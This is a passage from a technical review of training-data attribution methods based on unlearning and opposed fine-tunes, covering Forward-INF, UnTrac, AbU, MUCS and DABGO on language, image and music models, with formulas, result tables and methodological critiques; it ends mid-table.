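$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{r_q},$$

where $Q$ is the set of queries. A method that always puts a proponent first scores 1, and one that always has its first proponent in fifth place scores 0.2.

On the language model mT5 with 15,000 candidates, Forward-INF had an MRR of 0.2101, compared with 0.1658 for TracIn. With 20,000 candidates, Forward-INF had an MRR of 0.1927 and TracIn 0.1532. Forward-INF also processed about 1,306 queries a minute, more than four times TracIn's 308, even though TracIn computed gradients for only one layer.

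The accuracy figures partly reflect this speed. Ko and colleagues limited the running time of both methods, and they attribute TracIn's lower scores to the fact that it could not process enough examples in that time. The comparison therefore shows which method gives better results within a time limit, but not whether loss changes identify proponents better than gradients do. On a paraphrased version of the task, Forward-INF's lead in MRR was smaller (0.2031 against TracIn's 0.1868), and precision was almost equal (0.1551 and 0.1549).

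TracIn is also a weak baseline on this benchmark. Akyürek and colleagues found that every attribution method they tried, including an improved TracIn, did worse than keyword search with BM25. Ko and colleagues compared Forward-INF with BM25 only through an example. They argue that keyword search can't explain why a particular model gives a particular answer. That is true, but the benchmark rewards finding sentences that state the fact. The benchmark also leaves out indirect evidence. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model might infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu, which the benchmark usually wouldn't count as a proponent.

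### Unlearning whole datasets

Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, apply unlearning to whole datasets and do it in both directions. Their main method, UnTrac, takes one training dataset $Z$ at a time, runs gradient ascent on it, and measures how much the loss on a test dataset $Z'$ rises:

$$\mathrm{UnTrac}(Z',Z)=\sum_{z'\in Z'}\big[\ell(z',\theta_{\text{without }Z})-\ell(z',\theta)\big],$$

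where $\theta_{\text{without }Z}$ stands for the parameters after unlearning. This imitates the removal of $Z$ directly and doesn't rely on the mirrored hypothesis. *GUDA* (2026) uses a similar approach for image generators, unlearning each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and comparing the results with models retrained without that class.

UnTrac needs a separate unlearning run for every training dataset. Isonuma and Titov's alternative, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test dataset once and measures the rise in loss on each training dataset. It is essentially Forward-INF with the scores summed over a dataset, except that it uses the Adam optimiser by default. In their pretraining experiment, UnTrac took about four hours for each training dataset and UnTrac-Inv took about 30 minutes for each test dataset, not counting the time to measure the losses. At those rates, with eight training datasets and one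 test dataset, UnTrac takes about 32 hours and UnTrac-Inv about half an hour.

A single unlearning step on all the data at once connects both methods to the older formulas. Write $g_Z$ and $g_{Z'}$ for the summed gradients of the two datasets. To first order, the test loss rises by $g_{Z'}$ times the parameter shift, and the shift depends on the optimiser:

| Update rule | Parameter shift when unlearning $Z$ | Rise in test loss |
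|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | $\eta\,g_Z$ | $\eta\,g_{Z'}\cdot g_Z$ |
| Ascent with a fixed step length | $\eta\,g_Z/\lVert g_Z\rVert$ | $\eta\,g_{Z'}\cdot g_Z/\lVert g_Z\rVert$ |
| Newton's method | $H^{-1}g_Z$ | $g_{Z'}^{\top}H^{-1}g_Z$ |

The top row is the gradient dot product, or TracIn at one checkpoint. The bottom row is the influence function up to a constant. The middle row ranks training datasets in the same order as the cosine of the angle between the gradients, because it lacks only the factor $1/\lVert g_{Z'}\rVert$, which is the same for every dataset. Isonuma and Titov say that Adam and the related optimiser RMSProp correspond to this row. This is only roughly right, because these optimisers rescale each parameter separately instead of dividing the whole gradient by its length.

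UnTrac-Inv also doesn't rank training datasets by cosine. Unlearning the test dataset with a fixed step length divides the score by $\lVert g_{Z'}\rVert$, which is the same for every training dataset, so the score still depends on $\lVert g_Z\rVert$. In the two-parameter example, a step of length 0.1 on A raises the query's loss by 0.10, and an equal step on B raises it by 0.02, so UnTrac ranks A first. An equal step on the query still raises B's loss more than A's, so UnTrac-Inv ranks B first. Normalising the update therefore corrects for long training gradients only when the update is on the training data.

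### Crossing task with answer format

Unlearning a dataset may damage something more general than the model's knowledge of its content. For example, a model that unlearns a set of questions with numerical answers might stop answering any question in digits. It would then do worse on every test with numerical answers, so a training dataset could look influential just because its answers have the same format as the test's.

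To check for this, Isonuma and Titov fine-tuned T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on four small datasets that pair each of two tasks with each of two answer formats. They used two such sets of datasets. In set A, the test asks which number comes after a given number and expects a digit. The training datasets ask for the next number in digits, the next number in words, the length of a word in digits, and the length of a word in words. Set B has the same structure, but its tasks are a puzzle about removing characters from a string and a question about parts of speech, and its answers are letters or digits. Each dataset has 256 examples. To get the ground truth, they retrained the model with each dataset left out in turn. They then rescaled each method's four values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and averaged over four runs.

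| Training dataset | A: retraining | A: UnTrac | A: UnTrac-Inv | B: retraining | B: UnTrac | B: UnTrac-Inv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, same format | 1.263 | 1.443 | 0.980 | 1.150 | 1.492 | 1.056 |
| Same task, other format | 0.692 | 0.344 | 1.014 | 0.837 | 0.175 | 0.905 |
| Other task, same format | −1.064 | −0.574 | −1.104 | −1.025 | −0.414 | −0.716 |
| Other task, other format | −0.891 | −1.212 | −0.891 | −0.962 | −1.253 | −1.245 |

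Both methods score the two datasets with the right task above the two with the wrong one, and Isonuma and Titov conclude that answer format doesn't affect the methods too much. This seems to understate its effect on UnTrac. Averaged over the two tasks, sharing the test's format raised UnTrac's score by 0.87 in set A and 1.08 in set B, but raised the retraining value by only 0.20 and 0.13. In set B, the effect of format was about two-thirds as large as that of task on UnTrac's scores, but only about a sixteenth as large on the retraining values.

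UnTrac-Inv came much closer, with format effects of −0.12 and 0.34. The other methods had mixed results. In set A, TracIn gave a score of only 0.090 to the dataset with the right task and format, but 1.575 to the dataset with the same task in the other format. The cosine of the gradients did better than Isonuma and Titov's discussion suggests. In set B, its scores of 1.197, 0.708, −1.307 and −0.598 fit the retraining values about as well as UnTrac-Inv's, and better than UnTrac's.

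### Eight pretraining datasets

In the larger experiment, Isonuma and Titov pretrained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on eight sources, including books, news, Wikipedia and web pages. They asked which sources make the model more likely to produce the texts in three test sets: toxic statements about minorities (ToxiGen), sentences that pair occupations with gendered pronouns (WinoBias), and false answers to questions (TruthfulQA). They again retrained the model without each source in turn, but kept the number of training steps fixed so that large sources wouldn't look more influential than they are.

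One version of the experiment used 40,000 examples from every source, and another used between 16,000 and 96,000. The table gives Pearson correlations with the retraining results, and its last column shows the best of five gradient-based methods.

| Test set | Source sizes | UnTrac | UnTrac-Inv | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Equal | 0.419 | 0.372 | 0.207 |
| WinoBias | Equal | 0.743 | 0.813 | 0.559 |
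| TruthfulQA | Equal | 0.314 | 0.582 | 0.591 |
| ToxiGen | Unequal | 0.403 | 0.393 | 0.071 |
| WinoBias | Unequal | 0.518 | 0.275 | 0.584 |
| TruthfulQA | Unequal | 0.246 | 0.360 | 0.081 |

The unlearning methods have a positive correlation in every row. Even with equal sizes, TracIn is the only gradient method that does. But each correlation is calculated from eight points, and with so few, chance alone produces a value beyond ±0.7 about one time in twenty. Isonuma and Titov acknowledge that such correlations can't be statistically significant. They split each test set into several parts and averaged the results, which reduces noise from the choice of test texts but doesn't add training sources.

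UnTrac-Inv's clearest lead is on ToxiGen, the test set the researchers also used to choose their methods' settings. But the lead depends on the measure, since with sources of equal size, UnTrac-Inv's rank correlation there is only 0.118, below TracIn's 0.337. Two sources, web pages from Pile-CC and novels from BookCorpus, influenced ToxiGen much more than the rest, so UnTrac-Inv may have detected these large effects while ranking the other sources poorly. That would still help someone looking for the main source of toxic text.

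The results depend heavily on the optimiser. On ToxiGen with equal sizes, UnTrac-Inv's correlation was about 0.38 with Adam and 0.31 with Adafactor, but −0.23 with RMSProp and −0.10 with plain gradient ascent. UnTrac did well with all three adaptive optimisers (Adam, Adafactor and RMSProp) but scored −0.15 with plain ascent. Isonuma and Titov used the same learning rate throughout, and at a rate suited to Adam, plain ascent probably hardly changes the model. Its scores should then reproduce those of the gradient dot product, whose correlation was −0.12. With plain ascent, the two directions of unlearning agree with each other, as the theory predicts, but neither agrees with retraining.

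The number of steps poses a similar problem. UnTrac-Inv should match UnTrac best after a single step on a large batch, yet both did poorly after one step. UnTrac improved with more steps and then stayed steady. UnTrac-Inv never worked well when it unlearned the test examples one at a time. With all 256 in one batch, its correlation with retraining rose for the first several steps and then gradually fell.

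## How can the unlearning be kept from damaging the whole model?

Forward-INF follows only the query's gradient, so nothing in it protects what the model has learned about other texts. The loss on a text grows without limit as its probability falls towards zero, so the ascent has no natural end and keeps moving the parameters further from their trained values. After enough steps, the model predicts everything badly, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

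If the damage raised every training example's loss by the same amount, it would be harmless, because the ranking would stay the same. But some examples are more fragile than others. When the parameters shift by $\Delta$, the loss on a training example changes by

$$s(z)\approx g_z^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H_z\Delta,$$

where $H_z$ is the Hessian of that example's own loss. Suppose that a small shift contributes 0.05 and 0.01 to the score of the page of boat times, and 0.001 and 0.02 to the score of an unrelated chemistry abstract. The page then leads by 0.060 to 0.021. A shift ten times as long multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 100, so the scores become 1.50 and 2.01, and the abstract ranks first.

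### Weighting the step by the Fisher matrix

*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* restores the term that Forward-INF drops. Its method, attribution by unlearning (AbU), looks for parameters that raise the query's loss but keep the total loss on the $n$ training examples low:

$$-\ell(q,\theta)+\sum_{z}\ell(z,\theta)\;\approx\;-\ell(q,\theta)+\tfrac{n}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}F(\theta-\theta_0)+\text{constant}.$$

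The approximation assumes the training gradient is zero at the original parameters $\theta_0$ and uses the Fisher matrix $F$ in place of the Hessian. The penalty comes from elastic weight consolidation, a technique for training a network on new tasks without making it forget old ones. One Newton step on this objective is the Fisher-weighted ascent step from the symmetry argument, $\theta'=\theta_0+\gamma F^{-1}g_q$.

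AbU keeps only the diagonal of $F$ and divides each entry of the query's gradient by the matching diagonal entry. Parameters on which many training examples depend therefore hardly move. For example, if the query's gradient is $(1,1)$ and the Fisher diagonal is $(100,1)$, a plain step of $(0.1,0.1)$ raises the query's loss by 0.2 and the average training loss by about 0.5. The weighted step $(0.002,0.198)$ raises the query's loss by the same amount, but the training loss by only about 0.02.

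Estimating the diagonal requires computing gradients on the training data, which Forward-INF was designed to avoid, but it only has to be done once. For a model trained on 118,287 captioned photographs from the MSCOCO collection, it took 591,435 gradient samples, or five passes over the data.

The model in question is a *diffusion model*, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. In training, it sees an image mixed with noise $u$ at strength $\sigma$, together with a caption $c$, and learns to predict the noise. Its loss for one draw of noise is

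$$\ell_{\sigma,u}(z,\theta)=\lVert u-f_\theta(x_{\sigma,u},\sigma,c)\rVert^2,$$

where $x_{\sigma,u}$ is the noisy image and $f_\theta$ is the network. The loss on the image, $\ell(z,\theta)$, is the average over many draws.

AbU's main test used 110 generated images. For each image and each attribution method, the researchers removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 top-ranked training images, retrained the model from scratch and measured how much its loss on the generated image increased. The table gives these increases in thousandths. DINO is a network that compares images by their visual features, and D-TRAK is a gradient-based attribution method for diffusion models.

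| Method | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Plain ascent, one step | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| DINO similarity | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| AbU, all weights | 5.5 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| AbU, selected weights | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 |

The selected weights are the key and value matrices in the layers that connect the caption to the image. Removing AbU's top 500 images, 0.42% of the data, hurt the model's prediction of the query as much as removing about 57,500 random ones. But AbU's lead over D-TRAK is within the margin of error, and removing the images D-TRAK chose changed the pixels of the regenerated images more.

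Plain ascent did no better than chance, even with its best-performing step size. The damage it does to the model may be part of the reason. In a separate test, the researchers unlearned one image, regenerated 99 unrelated ones and measured how far these had drifted from the originals. The mean squared error was 0.033 with plain ascent and 0.022 with AbU. When AbU updated all the weights, however, the error was 0.039, worse than with plain ascent, yet this version still identified influential images well. Some of the Fisher matrix's benefit therefore probably comes from its other effect, which is to turn the score from a plain dot product into an approximate influence function.

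A better approximation of the matrix improves the results further. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) replaced the diagonal with EK-FAC, an approximation that includes some interactions between parameters in the same layer. Removing 4,000 images raised the loss by 10.7 thousandths with EK-FAC, compared with 9.8 thousandths with the diagonal.

### Unlearning a piece of music

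In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025) applied AbU to a text-to-music model they had trained on 115,000 tracks, about 4,356 hours. To choose the settings, they unlearned 40 training tracks one at a time and checked whether each track came first in its own ranking. Ko and colleagues used the same easy test to tune Forward-INF.

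The first attempt failed, with the unlearned track ranking about 6,616th on average. The model works on clips of up to two minutes, and its training code pads shorter tracks with silence, so unlearning a short track meant unlearning mostly silence. Leaving the padding out of all the loss calculations brought the average rank to 1.0, but some very short tracks then appeared near the top for many different targets. Choi and colleagues settled on leaving out the padding during unlearning and including it, as in training, when they scored the training tracks, which also gave an average rank of 1.0.

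In all the settings Choi and colleagues reported, including the one that failed, a standard measure of the quality of the generated music stayed at about 110.5, so an undamaged model can still give a poor ranking. The best choice of weights to update also differed from the best choice for images. Updating only the key and value matrices gave an average rank of 103.2, so they updated all the transformer layers.

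They validated the method with this self-ranking test and did not retrain the model without the top-ranked tracks. Retraining would take a lot of compute, but so does the attribution. One unlearning step took about 20 minutes on an H100 graphics processor, and computing the losses on all the tracks took another five hours on eight H100s. *TrueMuse* (Yu and Liu, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 648 music models fine-tuned on small, known sets of clips, which could provide an independent check. It left out the unlearning method, partly because the method's code was not public.

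### Training on the data while unlearning the query

The Fisher penalty is only an approximation of the training loss, and it becomes less accurate as the parameters move away from $\theta_0$. Serrà and colleagues use the training loss itself. Their method, MUCS (mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew), fine-tunes a copy of the model on batches of training data and on the query at the same time, minimising

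$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ell(z,\theta)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,u}\big[\min\big(\ell_{\sigma,u}(q,\theta),\,\ell_{\text{null}}\big)\big].$$

The first term preserves what the model learned from its training data. The second raises the loss on the query, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2. The constant $\ell_{\text{null}}$ is the average loss of a network with random parameters, so it represents the loss of a model that has learned nothing about the query. Once the loss for a draw of noise exceeds this cap, the minimum is constant and its gradient is zero, so that draw no longer contributes to the unlearning. Fine-tuning stops when the average capped loss reaches 95% of $\ell_{\text{null}}$.

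The number of steps therefore depends on the query, whereas Forward-INF and AbU use a fixed number for all queries. A fixed number may have little effect on an image the model has learned well and far too much on one it has barely learned. The rest of the set-up follows the original training, except that the learning rate is ten times lower and the updates change only the weights in the MLP layers, which process each position in the image separately.

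The same cap would be easy to set for a language model. An untrained GPT-2 gives each of its 50,257 tokens roughly the same probability, so its loss is about $\ln 50{,}257\approx10.8$. In the ferry example, the unlearning would stop when the probability of "Mallaig" had fallen from 0.25 to a few in 100,000. The small-step theory behind the mirrored hypothesis doesn't cover such a large change, so the case for MUCS rests on retraining tests.

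### Comparing losses under the same noise

MUCS also changes the score. Write $\theta'$ for the parameters after unlearning. For each training example, MUCS computes

$$s(z)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\ell_j(z,\theta')-\ell_j(z,\theta_0)}{|\ell_j(z,\theta')|+|\ell_j(z,\theta_0)|+\delta},$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss under the $j$-th draw of noise, $m$ is 100, and $\delta=0.001$ prevents division by zero. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a score of 0.33, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.09, although plain subtraction would score both at 0.1. The division keeps examples with unusually high losses from dominating the ranking.

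Both models see the same noise in every draw, and so do all the training images. This matters because a diffusion model's loss on one image varies a lot with the noise. Suppose it is 0.30 under one draw and 0.50 under another, and unlearning raises both by 0.01. With matched draws, the difference is 0.01 each time. With unmatched draws, it might be 0.21 or −0.19. In general, the variance of the difference is

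$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell'-\ell)=\mathrm{Var}(\ell')+\mathrm{Var}(\ell)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell',\ell),$$

and matching makes the last term large enough to cancel most of the other two.

Unmatched noise is especially harmful if a developer stores the original model's losses and reuses them for every query, because an image whose stored loss happened to be too low would get an inflated score every time. Storing the noise draws along with the losses avoids this. Language models don't have this problem, since the loss on a text is the same on every forward pass if dropout and other random features of training are switched off.

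The last change is to the noise strengths, which MUCS takes from the schedule the model follows when it generates an image. It leaves out the final 30% of that schedule, which affects only fine detail and texture, so the score gives more weight to layout, objects and colour.

### The retraining comparison

Serrà and colleagues compared MUCS with earlier methods on the datasets CIFAR10, ArtBench10 (paintings) and COCO (captioned photographs). Diffusion models make this comparison easier because, even after retraining without a random 40% of the data, they generate almost the same image from the same noise. A large change therefore suggests that the removed images mattered.

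In each run, the researchers generated 20 images and used each method to select the top 2% of the training set for each image. For each method, they removed all the selected examples together, up to 40% of the data, retrained the model from scratch and generated the 20 images again from the same noise. They then compared each new image with the original using four similarity measures. Six runs gave 120 images per method and dataset.

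The result is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that an image regenerated after a method's removals is less like its original than one regenerated after random removals. A value of 0.5 means the method does no better than random removal, and 1 means perfect separation. The table gives averages over the four similarity measures. CLIP and DINO both compare images by their features, and DAS and D-TRAK are both gradient-based.

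| Method | CIFAR10 | ArtBench10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| DINO similarity | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| Forward-INF | 0.539 | 0.642 | 0.624 |
| AbU | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

MUCS had the highest average on every dataset. It took 23 to 57 minutes per query on one H100, less than Forward-INF, AbU and both gradient-based methods. Its lead was smallest on COCO, where DINO and CLIP did better on one of the four similarity measures.

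AbU's scores are hard to reconcile with its own test, in which it clearly outperformed DINO on the same kind of photographs. One reason may be that Serrà and colleagues tuned Forward-INF and AbU only on CIFAR10, but tuned D-TRAK and DAS on each dataset. The ArtBench10 and COCO results may therefore understate what the older unlearning methods can do. Tuning doesn't explain the gap on CIFAR10, where Forward-INF and AbU both stayed close to 0.5. The models also differed. AbU's own test used a model that works on compressed images and has layers linking the caption to the image, and AbU did best when it updated only parts of those layers. The CIFAR10 model in the later test takes no caption, so it has no such layers.

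AbU also tended to choose the same training images for different queries. On average, its lists for two different queries shared 26% to 40% of their images, compared with 2% for random lists and 3% to 4% for MUCS. Fragile images or noisy stored losses could cause this. A similar problem occurs outside unlearning. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several gradient-based methods on music generators and found that part of the scores was common to all outputs in every case.

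The overlap may also have put AbU at a disadvantage in the retraining test. Twenty random lists of 2% cover about a third of the training set, but twenty lists that share many images cover less, so the model keeps more of its data and its images are likely to change less. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test using random removals of equal size. It didn't include Forward-INF or AbU, but MUCS did about as well as before, with 0.870 on CIFAR10, 0.850 on ArtBench10 and 0.738 on COCO. The two studies share an author, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

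Their own gradient-based method, TID, scored 0.835, 0.889 and 0.783, beating MUCS on two of the three datasets. Unlearning therefore no longer has a clear advantage over gradient-based methods in image generators.

### Which parts of MUCS matter

Serrà and colleagues changed one part of MUCS at a time and repeated the COCO test. The percentages are relative to the full method's AUC of 0.757.

| Change | AUC | Relative change |
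|---|---|---|
| Unmatched noise | 0.614 | −19.0% |
| Plain subtraction of losses | 0.714 | −5.7% |
| Noise strengths as in training | 0.718 | −5.3% |
| No loss cap, always 109 steps | 0.725 | −4.2% |
| Unlearning whole transformer blocks | 0.732 | −3.3% |

Matched noise matters far more than anything else. Without it, MUCS scores 0.614, and since 0.5 is chance, it loses more than half of its advantage over random removal. That score is slightly below the 0.624 of Forward-INF, which also used unmatched noise. Much of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from how the losses are measured and not from the more careful unlearning. Running Forward-INF or AbU with matched noise would test this, but the comparison doesn't include it. None of the ablations removes the fine-tuning on training data either, so its contribution is unknown.

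The smaller differences are less certain. When Liu and colleagues ran MUCS on COCO, the standard error over six runs was 0.022, so a drop of 0.03 could easily be chance. But results from a second method, TID, also support matched noise and some form of normalisation. Unmatched noise lowered TID's AUC on CIFAR10 by 9.2%, and keeping the lengths of the gradients lowered it by 6.2%.

These results suggest that the largest improvement in MUCS addresses a problem that language models don't have. The loss cap, the training on original data and the normalised score could all work for language models, but the evidence for them is weaker and comes only from images.

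### Turning slow scores into a fast lookup

All of these unlearning methods still run every training example through a newly changed model for each query. With AbU, this took Wang and colleagues 2.28 hours per generated image on the MSCOCO model, although generating the image took only 21.5 seconds. They therefore trained a small network to predict the rankings:

1. Generate 5,000 images and, for each one, use DINO to find the 10,000 most similar training images.
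2. Rank these candidates with the EK-FAC version of AbU, which gives 50 million ranks in total.
3. Train the network to turn DINO's image features and CLIP's caption features into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a generated image's embedding is closest to those of its top-ranked training images.
4. Store the embeddings of all the training images, and answer each new query by finding the nearest ones.

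A query then takes 18.7 milliseconds, over 400,000 times faster than with the slow method. In the retraining test, removing the 4,000 images selected by the lookup raised the loss on the query by 0.00935. This is about 81% of the slow method's advantage over random removal, compared with 63% for the same features without the extra training.

The lookup can't be more reliable than the scores it learned from. It also learns to miss influential images that look nothing like the query, because during training Wang and colleagues gave the lowest rank to any image outside the 10,000 nearest neighbours, whether or not it was influential. Finally, it predicts only ranks, which don't show whether a few images had a large influence or thousands had a little each.

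Wang and colleagues applied the same procedure to Stable Diffusion, where retraining would have taken too much compute. They could therefore check only how well the lookup reproduced AbU's rankings, not whether either method finds influential images. The rankings followed the captions more closely than on MSCOCO, and a lookup without caption features was much worse at reproducing them.

Liu and colleagues' lookup, TIDE, is trained using TID rather than an unlearning method. TID can score all pairs of images in a training batch at once, so TIDE trains on new comparisons at every step and doesn't need a large set of rankings computed in advance. Its embeddings come from the diffusion model's internal activations. In the retraining test, TIDE scored 0.858 on CIFAR10, 0.850 on ArtBench10 and 0.748 on COCO. This is about as good as MUCS, and each query takes milliseconds.

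## What is gained by comparing two opposed fine-tunes?

A fragile text, such as the chemistry abstract that overtook the page of boat times, scores highly after unlearning because almost any large parameter shift raises its loss. A shift in the opposite direction should therefore raise its loss too. If a text shares something with the query, its loss should instead rise in one direction and fall in the other. Berdoz and colleagues use this difference in DABGO (data attribution via bidirectional gradient optimisation), a method for language models that compares two *opposed fine-tunes*. One copy of the model trains away from the query and the other trains towards it:

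1. Let the model generate a text, which becomes the query $q$.
2. Copy the model and take ten ascent steps on the query, weighted by the diagonal Fisher matrix to limit the damage to other texts. Call the resulting parameters $\theta_{\uparrow}$.
3. Copy the original model again and take ten descent steps with the same weighting, to get $\theta_{\downarrow}$.
4. Run each training example $z$ through both copies and take the absolute difference of its losses, $s(z)=|\ell(z,\theta_{\uparrow})-\ell(z,\theta_{\downarrow})|$.

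In the ferry example, the page of boat times might have a loss of 2.16 after the ascent and 2.05 after the descent, which gives it a score of 0.11. If the bread recipe's losses are 1.801 and 1.799, its score is 0.002.

This score doesn't use the original model's losses, so storing them saves no computation. Every query requires two passes over the training set, whereas Forward-INF needs only one after it has stored the original losses. Berdoz and colleagues consider this impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

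### Why the example's own curvature cancels

Suppose that a single ascent step shifts the parameters by $\Delta$ and a single descent step shifts them by $-\Delta$. The ascent changes the loss on a training example by about $g_z^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H_z\Delta$, as before, and the descent changes it by about

$$-g_z^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H_z\Delta.$$

The curvature term is the same in both changes because $\Delta$ appears in it twice, so the two minus signs cancel. Subtracting the second change from the first removes this term and leaves $2g_z^{\top}\Delta$, which is twice the product that the mirrored influence hypothesis relies on. Numerical analysts call this a central difference and use it to estimate slopes for the same reason.

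Suppose we add a fragile example, C, to the two-parameter model. Its gradient is $(0,2)$, so a step along the first parameter doesn't change its loss to first order, but the loss has a curvature of 20 in that direction. For simplicity, let the losses on A and B have no curvature. The query's gradient is still $(1,0)$ and the step is 0.1.

| Example | Gradient | Change after ascent | Change after descent | Opposed difference |
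|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(0.5,0)$ | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | $(1,5)$ | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | $(0,2)$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

With ascent alone, C ties with B and ranks above A, even though a small training step on C would not reduce the query's loss. Taking the difference between the two opposed fine-tunes removes C from the ranking. It does not correct B's score, which is still twice A's because B's gradient is longer.

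Examples like C seem to be common in real data, and they tend to be difficult. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, looked for a quick way to pick out hard problems for training reasoning models. They measured the loss on the first 100 tokens of each worked solution while shifting the model's parameters. The loss had higher curvature around the pretrained parameters for problems that a language model had labelled as harder. The loss at the pretrained parameters tracked difficulty poorly, but after a large enough shift in one direction it tracked difficulty well, so they use the shifted loss as a difficulty score. They shifted the model in a random direction, not along a query's gradient, but the same curvature would inflate the scores of difficult texts after ascent. An exact mirror-image step would cancel most of that inflation.

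### Why ten steps are not a mirror image

DABGO's two copies don't end up at exactly opposite points. For any two shifts $\Delta_{\uparrow}$ and $\Delta_{\downarrow}$, an expansion by Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, gives the difference in loss as

$$g_z^{\top}(\Delta_{\uparrow}-\Delta_{\downarrow})+\tfrac12(\Delta_{\uparrow}-\Delta_{\downarrow})^{\top}H_z(\Delta_{\uparrow}+\Delta_{\downarrow}),$$

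plus terms of third order. (They apply it to the loss on a query, but it holds for any text.) The curvature term vanishes only if the two shifts add up to zero.

After one step from the same starting point, they do. On the second step, each copy computes the query's gradient at its own new position, so the two gradients differ. Working through $K$ steps of size $\gamma$ gives, to leading order,

$$\Delta_{\uparrow}-\Delta_{\downarrow}\approx2K\gamma\,F^{-1}g_q,\qquad \Delta_{\uparrow}+\Delta_{\downarrow}\approx K(K-1)\gamma^2\,F^{-1}H_qF^{-1}g_q,$$

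where $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. The sum is zero for $K=1$ and grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At $K=10$ the factor $K(K-1)$ is 90, while the factor in the difference is only 20. Smaller steps help, since $\gamma$ is squared in the sum.

The asymmetry can be large for a text the model already predicts well. Suppose the query is one token with a probability of 0.9, and fine-tuning changes only the network's raw score for that token, with a learning rate of 1. Ten ascent steps lower the raw score by 1.81 and the probability to 0.60. Ten descent steps raise the raw score by only 0.73 and the probability to 0.95, because the gradient shrinks as the prediction improves. The ascent changes the raw score about two and a half times as much as the descent.

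In the two-parameter example, paths with the same imbalance might end at 0.18 and −0.07 along the first parameter. The opposed difference is then 0.125 for A, 0.25 for B and $\tfrac12\times20\times(0.18^2-0.07^2)=0.275$ for C, so C ranks first again. DABGO's ascent probably also goes further than its descent, because its queries come from the model and so contain many tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

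One remedy is to run only the ascent and reflect it, using $\theta_0-\Delta_{\uparrow}$ as the second copy. The two shifts then sum to exactly zero, and the scores of A, B and C are 0.18, 0.36 and 0. Ma and Nyarko describe this as a variant of their own method, which also compares opposed fine-tunes, that uses less compute. They warn that for very small changes it is less accurate than two separate runs. The ascent path bends as the gradient changes, and subtracting two separate runs mostly removes this bend, but reflection preserves it. Reflection is still the better choice if fragile examples are the main concern, since it removes their second-order term however long the path is.

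In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) use exact mirror steps for a related problem. They train language models on pairs of answers in which one is labelled as better. Some labels are wrong, so they learn how much weight to give each pair. To find out which pairs help, they move the model by equal amounts forwards and backwards along one direction and take the difference between each pair's two losses, which requires only forward passes. They keep the sign of the difference because helpful pairs should gain weight and harmful ones should lose it.

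### Tests on Wikipedia and old books

Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on GPT-2 models that they trained on known data, one on a subset of Wikipedia abstracts and another on Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly out-of-copyright books.

For the Wikipedia model, the prompt was just the name of a subject, such as "Mount Everest.", and the model wrote a sentence about it. The researchers attributed the whole generated sentence to training examples, whereas earlier work often did this for a short, human-written answer to a handcrafted prompt. For the Gutenberg model, the prompt was the first complete sentence of a passage that the model had not trained on, with one passage for each author. The researchers expected the most influential training texts to be similar in style to the source of the prompt.

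DABGO was compared with random selection and three other methods. BM25 matches keywords, Gecko is a neural network that compares texts by meaning, and TrackStar is the gradient-based method that Chang and colleagues developed. The main measure was the absolute tail-patch score, which counts rises and falls in the query's probability equally.

On Wikipedia, Berdoz and colleagues report that DABGO consistently beat the other methods, using 25 generated sentences. On Gutenberg, they claim that it consistently beat BM25 and TrackStar, but not Gecko, which matched style better than keyword search did. BM25 also scored higher than TrackStar, even though TrackStar is meant to measure influence and BM25 doesn't use the model.

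In one example, given the prompt "Ancient Rome.", the model described a civilisation "centered on the city of Rome". DABGO's top result was the abstract of Wikipedia's outline of ancient Rome, which contains that exact phrase. BM25 returned an article on Roman culture, Gecko returned one on Roman military campaigns, and TrackStar returned a list of rulers in the British Isles.

The other prompt came from *His Sombre Rivals*, a novel by Edward P. Roe, and the model continued it as a confused first-person account of a battle. DABGO and Gecko retrieved battle scenes from the same novel, while TrackStar's top result was a passage on imagination from a handbook of public speaking. DABGO's results are sensible, but a reader judges them by resemblance, which is a poor guide to influence.

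### Does the second direction help?

The comparison that bears most directly on opposed fine-tunes is an ablation on the Wikipedia model. Berdoz and colleagues ranked the training examples using only the ascent, only the descent, or both. With the top three examples, the absolute tail-patch scores were:

| Method | Score for $k=3$ |
|---|---|
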